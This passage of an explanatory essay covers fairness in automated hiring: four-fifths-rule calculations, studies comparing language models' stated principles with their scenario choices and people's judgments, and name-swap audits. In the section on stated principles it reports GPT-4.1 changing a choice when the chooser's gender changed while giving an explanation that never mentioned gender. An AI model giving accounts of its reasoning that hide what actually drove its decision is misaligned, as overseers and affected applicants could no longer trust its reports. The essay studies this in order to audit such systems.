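(30*t* + 70*f*) ÷ (50*t* + 50*f*) ≥ 0.8

which simplifies to *f* ≥ *t*/3. Unqualified people must pass at least a third as often as qualified ones. In the program as built, they pass a quarter as often. To reach the threshold and still fill 88 places, the program would have to become less accurate, passing about 73 percent of the qualified and 24 percent of the unqualified. It would then find 59 qualified people instead of 64. A perfect program would do worse still on the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.6. This is a good reason for the law to let employers defend an accurate test.

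The example also bears on the FTC's argument that disparate-impact rules force companies to decide by race. The company could leave the program unchanged and advertise more widely. If that raised the number of qualified applicants from B from 30 to 34 in every 100, the same program would select about 40 of every 100 applicants from B, and the ratio would rise to 0.81. The company could also look for a test that predicts performance equally well but makes different mistakes. Neither step requires giving the program anyone's group, though the company has to know the groups' selection rates to detect the problem.

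A sensible target for this program would keep the pass rates of qualified applicants from different groups within five percentage points of each other. This is consistent with both the survey results and a good recruiter's standards. The target would also require the company to justify the test and look for alternatives whenever the selection ratio falls below 0.8. People who want demographic parity would still object, and the company should be able to explain its choice to them.

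### Why a system's stated principles are not enough

If the screening program is a language model, asking it whether applicants' race or sex should matter is a poor way for the company to predict how it will rank them.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions, rephrased each one ten times and paired it with several scenarios that forced a choice. If a model endorses a principle in 90 percent of its general answers but follows it in 60 percent of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.3. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions on average, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

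The deviations on equality and fairness were the smallest of any category for both models, at 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini, but they are still large enough to matter in hiring. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees' pay should depend on their contribution. When asked why a colleague who contributed 5 percent less than others wanted equal bonuses, it chose the explanation that he wanted to maximize his pay. When the model was given that employee's role, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

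Some of the deviations are less serious than they look. The bonus scenarios ask about someone's motives, so neither answer contradicts the principle of pay for contribution. In another example, GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five but wouldn't have a car swerve into two people to save five, and many thoughtful people might draw a line there. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so they don't reveal preferences the way a callback does. But they do show that a model's answer to a general question can't replace a test on cases like the ones the system will handle. The models' explanations weren't reliable either. GPT-4.1 reversed its choice of a dating partner when the chooser was changed from Peter to Kate, but it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender.

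A company might instead ask a language model what *people* would think is fair, to save the cost of a survey. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on the kind of kidney decisions that Boerstler and colleagues studied. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with most people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted. In one set of comparisons, people tended to give more weight to age than to drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking.

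The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17 percent of people's answers favored the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the models' answers. When the researchers allowed a coin flip, people often chose it, but most models almost never did. This consistency can be good in a system that makes decisions, since patients in the same position should get the same treatment, but it is a serious fault in a substitute for a survey, because a 53 to 47 split could look like a consensus.

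Further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people improved the predictions of smaller models. The best of the four tested correctly predicted 77 percent of the same people's other decisions, up from 58 percent before the training. A simple decision tree did about as well. Training also made the models choose the coin flip more often, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice.

Newer models have a related problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It gave each model a description of a traveler's or tenant's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $260 for a room that costs $180, and up to $200 for a room that costs $150. The first room is the better deal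 by $30, so the model should also answer that the first room's price could rise by $30 before the person stopped preferring it.

These two ways of asking gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favored opposite options in 2 to 13 percent. The inconsistencies were generally small for flights and apartments, but much larger for hotels. Ford and colleagues didn't ask about fairness, and they note that people are inconsistent too, so the study can't show that models are worse. But a company that used a model to estimate how much applicants value equal treatment could get a different target just by rewording the question.

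### Checking the decisions

A company can audit its hiring program by taking real applications, changing only the names to suggest a different race or sex, and running both versions. The program can score each version independently, whereas an employer would notice the repeated application, so the comparison is much more precise than an ordinary audit of an employer. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications pass only with a white name and 10 pass only with a black name. The net gap is 2 percentage points, but a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100 times.

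A program can pass this test and still have a selection ratio of 0.76, since changing names doesn't change how many applicants in each group are qualified. It may also respond to other details that correlate with race, such as an applicant's school or neighborhood. The company therefore also has to measure results for each group.

Checking for a five-point gap takes more data than one round of hiring provides. Group B has only 30 qualified applicants, so each applicant's result changes the group's pass rate by 3.3 percentage points. Even if the program gives qualified people in both groups exactly an 80 percent chance of passing, their pass rates will differ by more than five points in over half of such rounds. To tell a real five-point gap from chance, the company would need around 500 qualified applicants in each group. It should combine the results of many rounds, and start the count again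 when it changes the program.

It also has to estimate how many qualified people the program rejects, which it can do by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. In the example, 10 of the 50 people rejected from A are qualified, as are 6 of the 62 rejected from B. A sample of 20 from each group would include about four qualified people from A and two from B. Those numbers are too small to prove anything in a single round, but they add up over a year. The interviewers shouldn't know that the program rejected these applicants, because they may rate them lower if they do.
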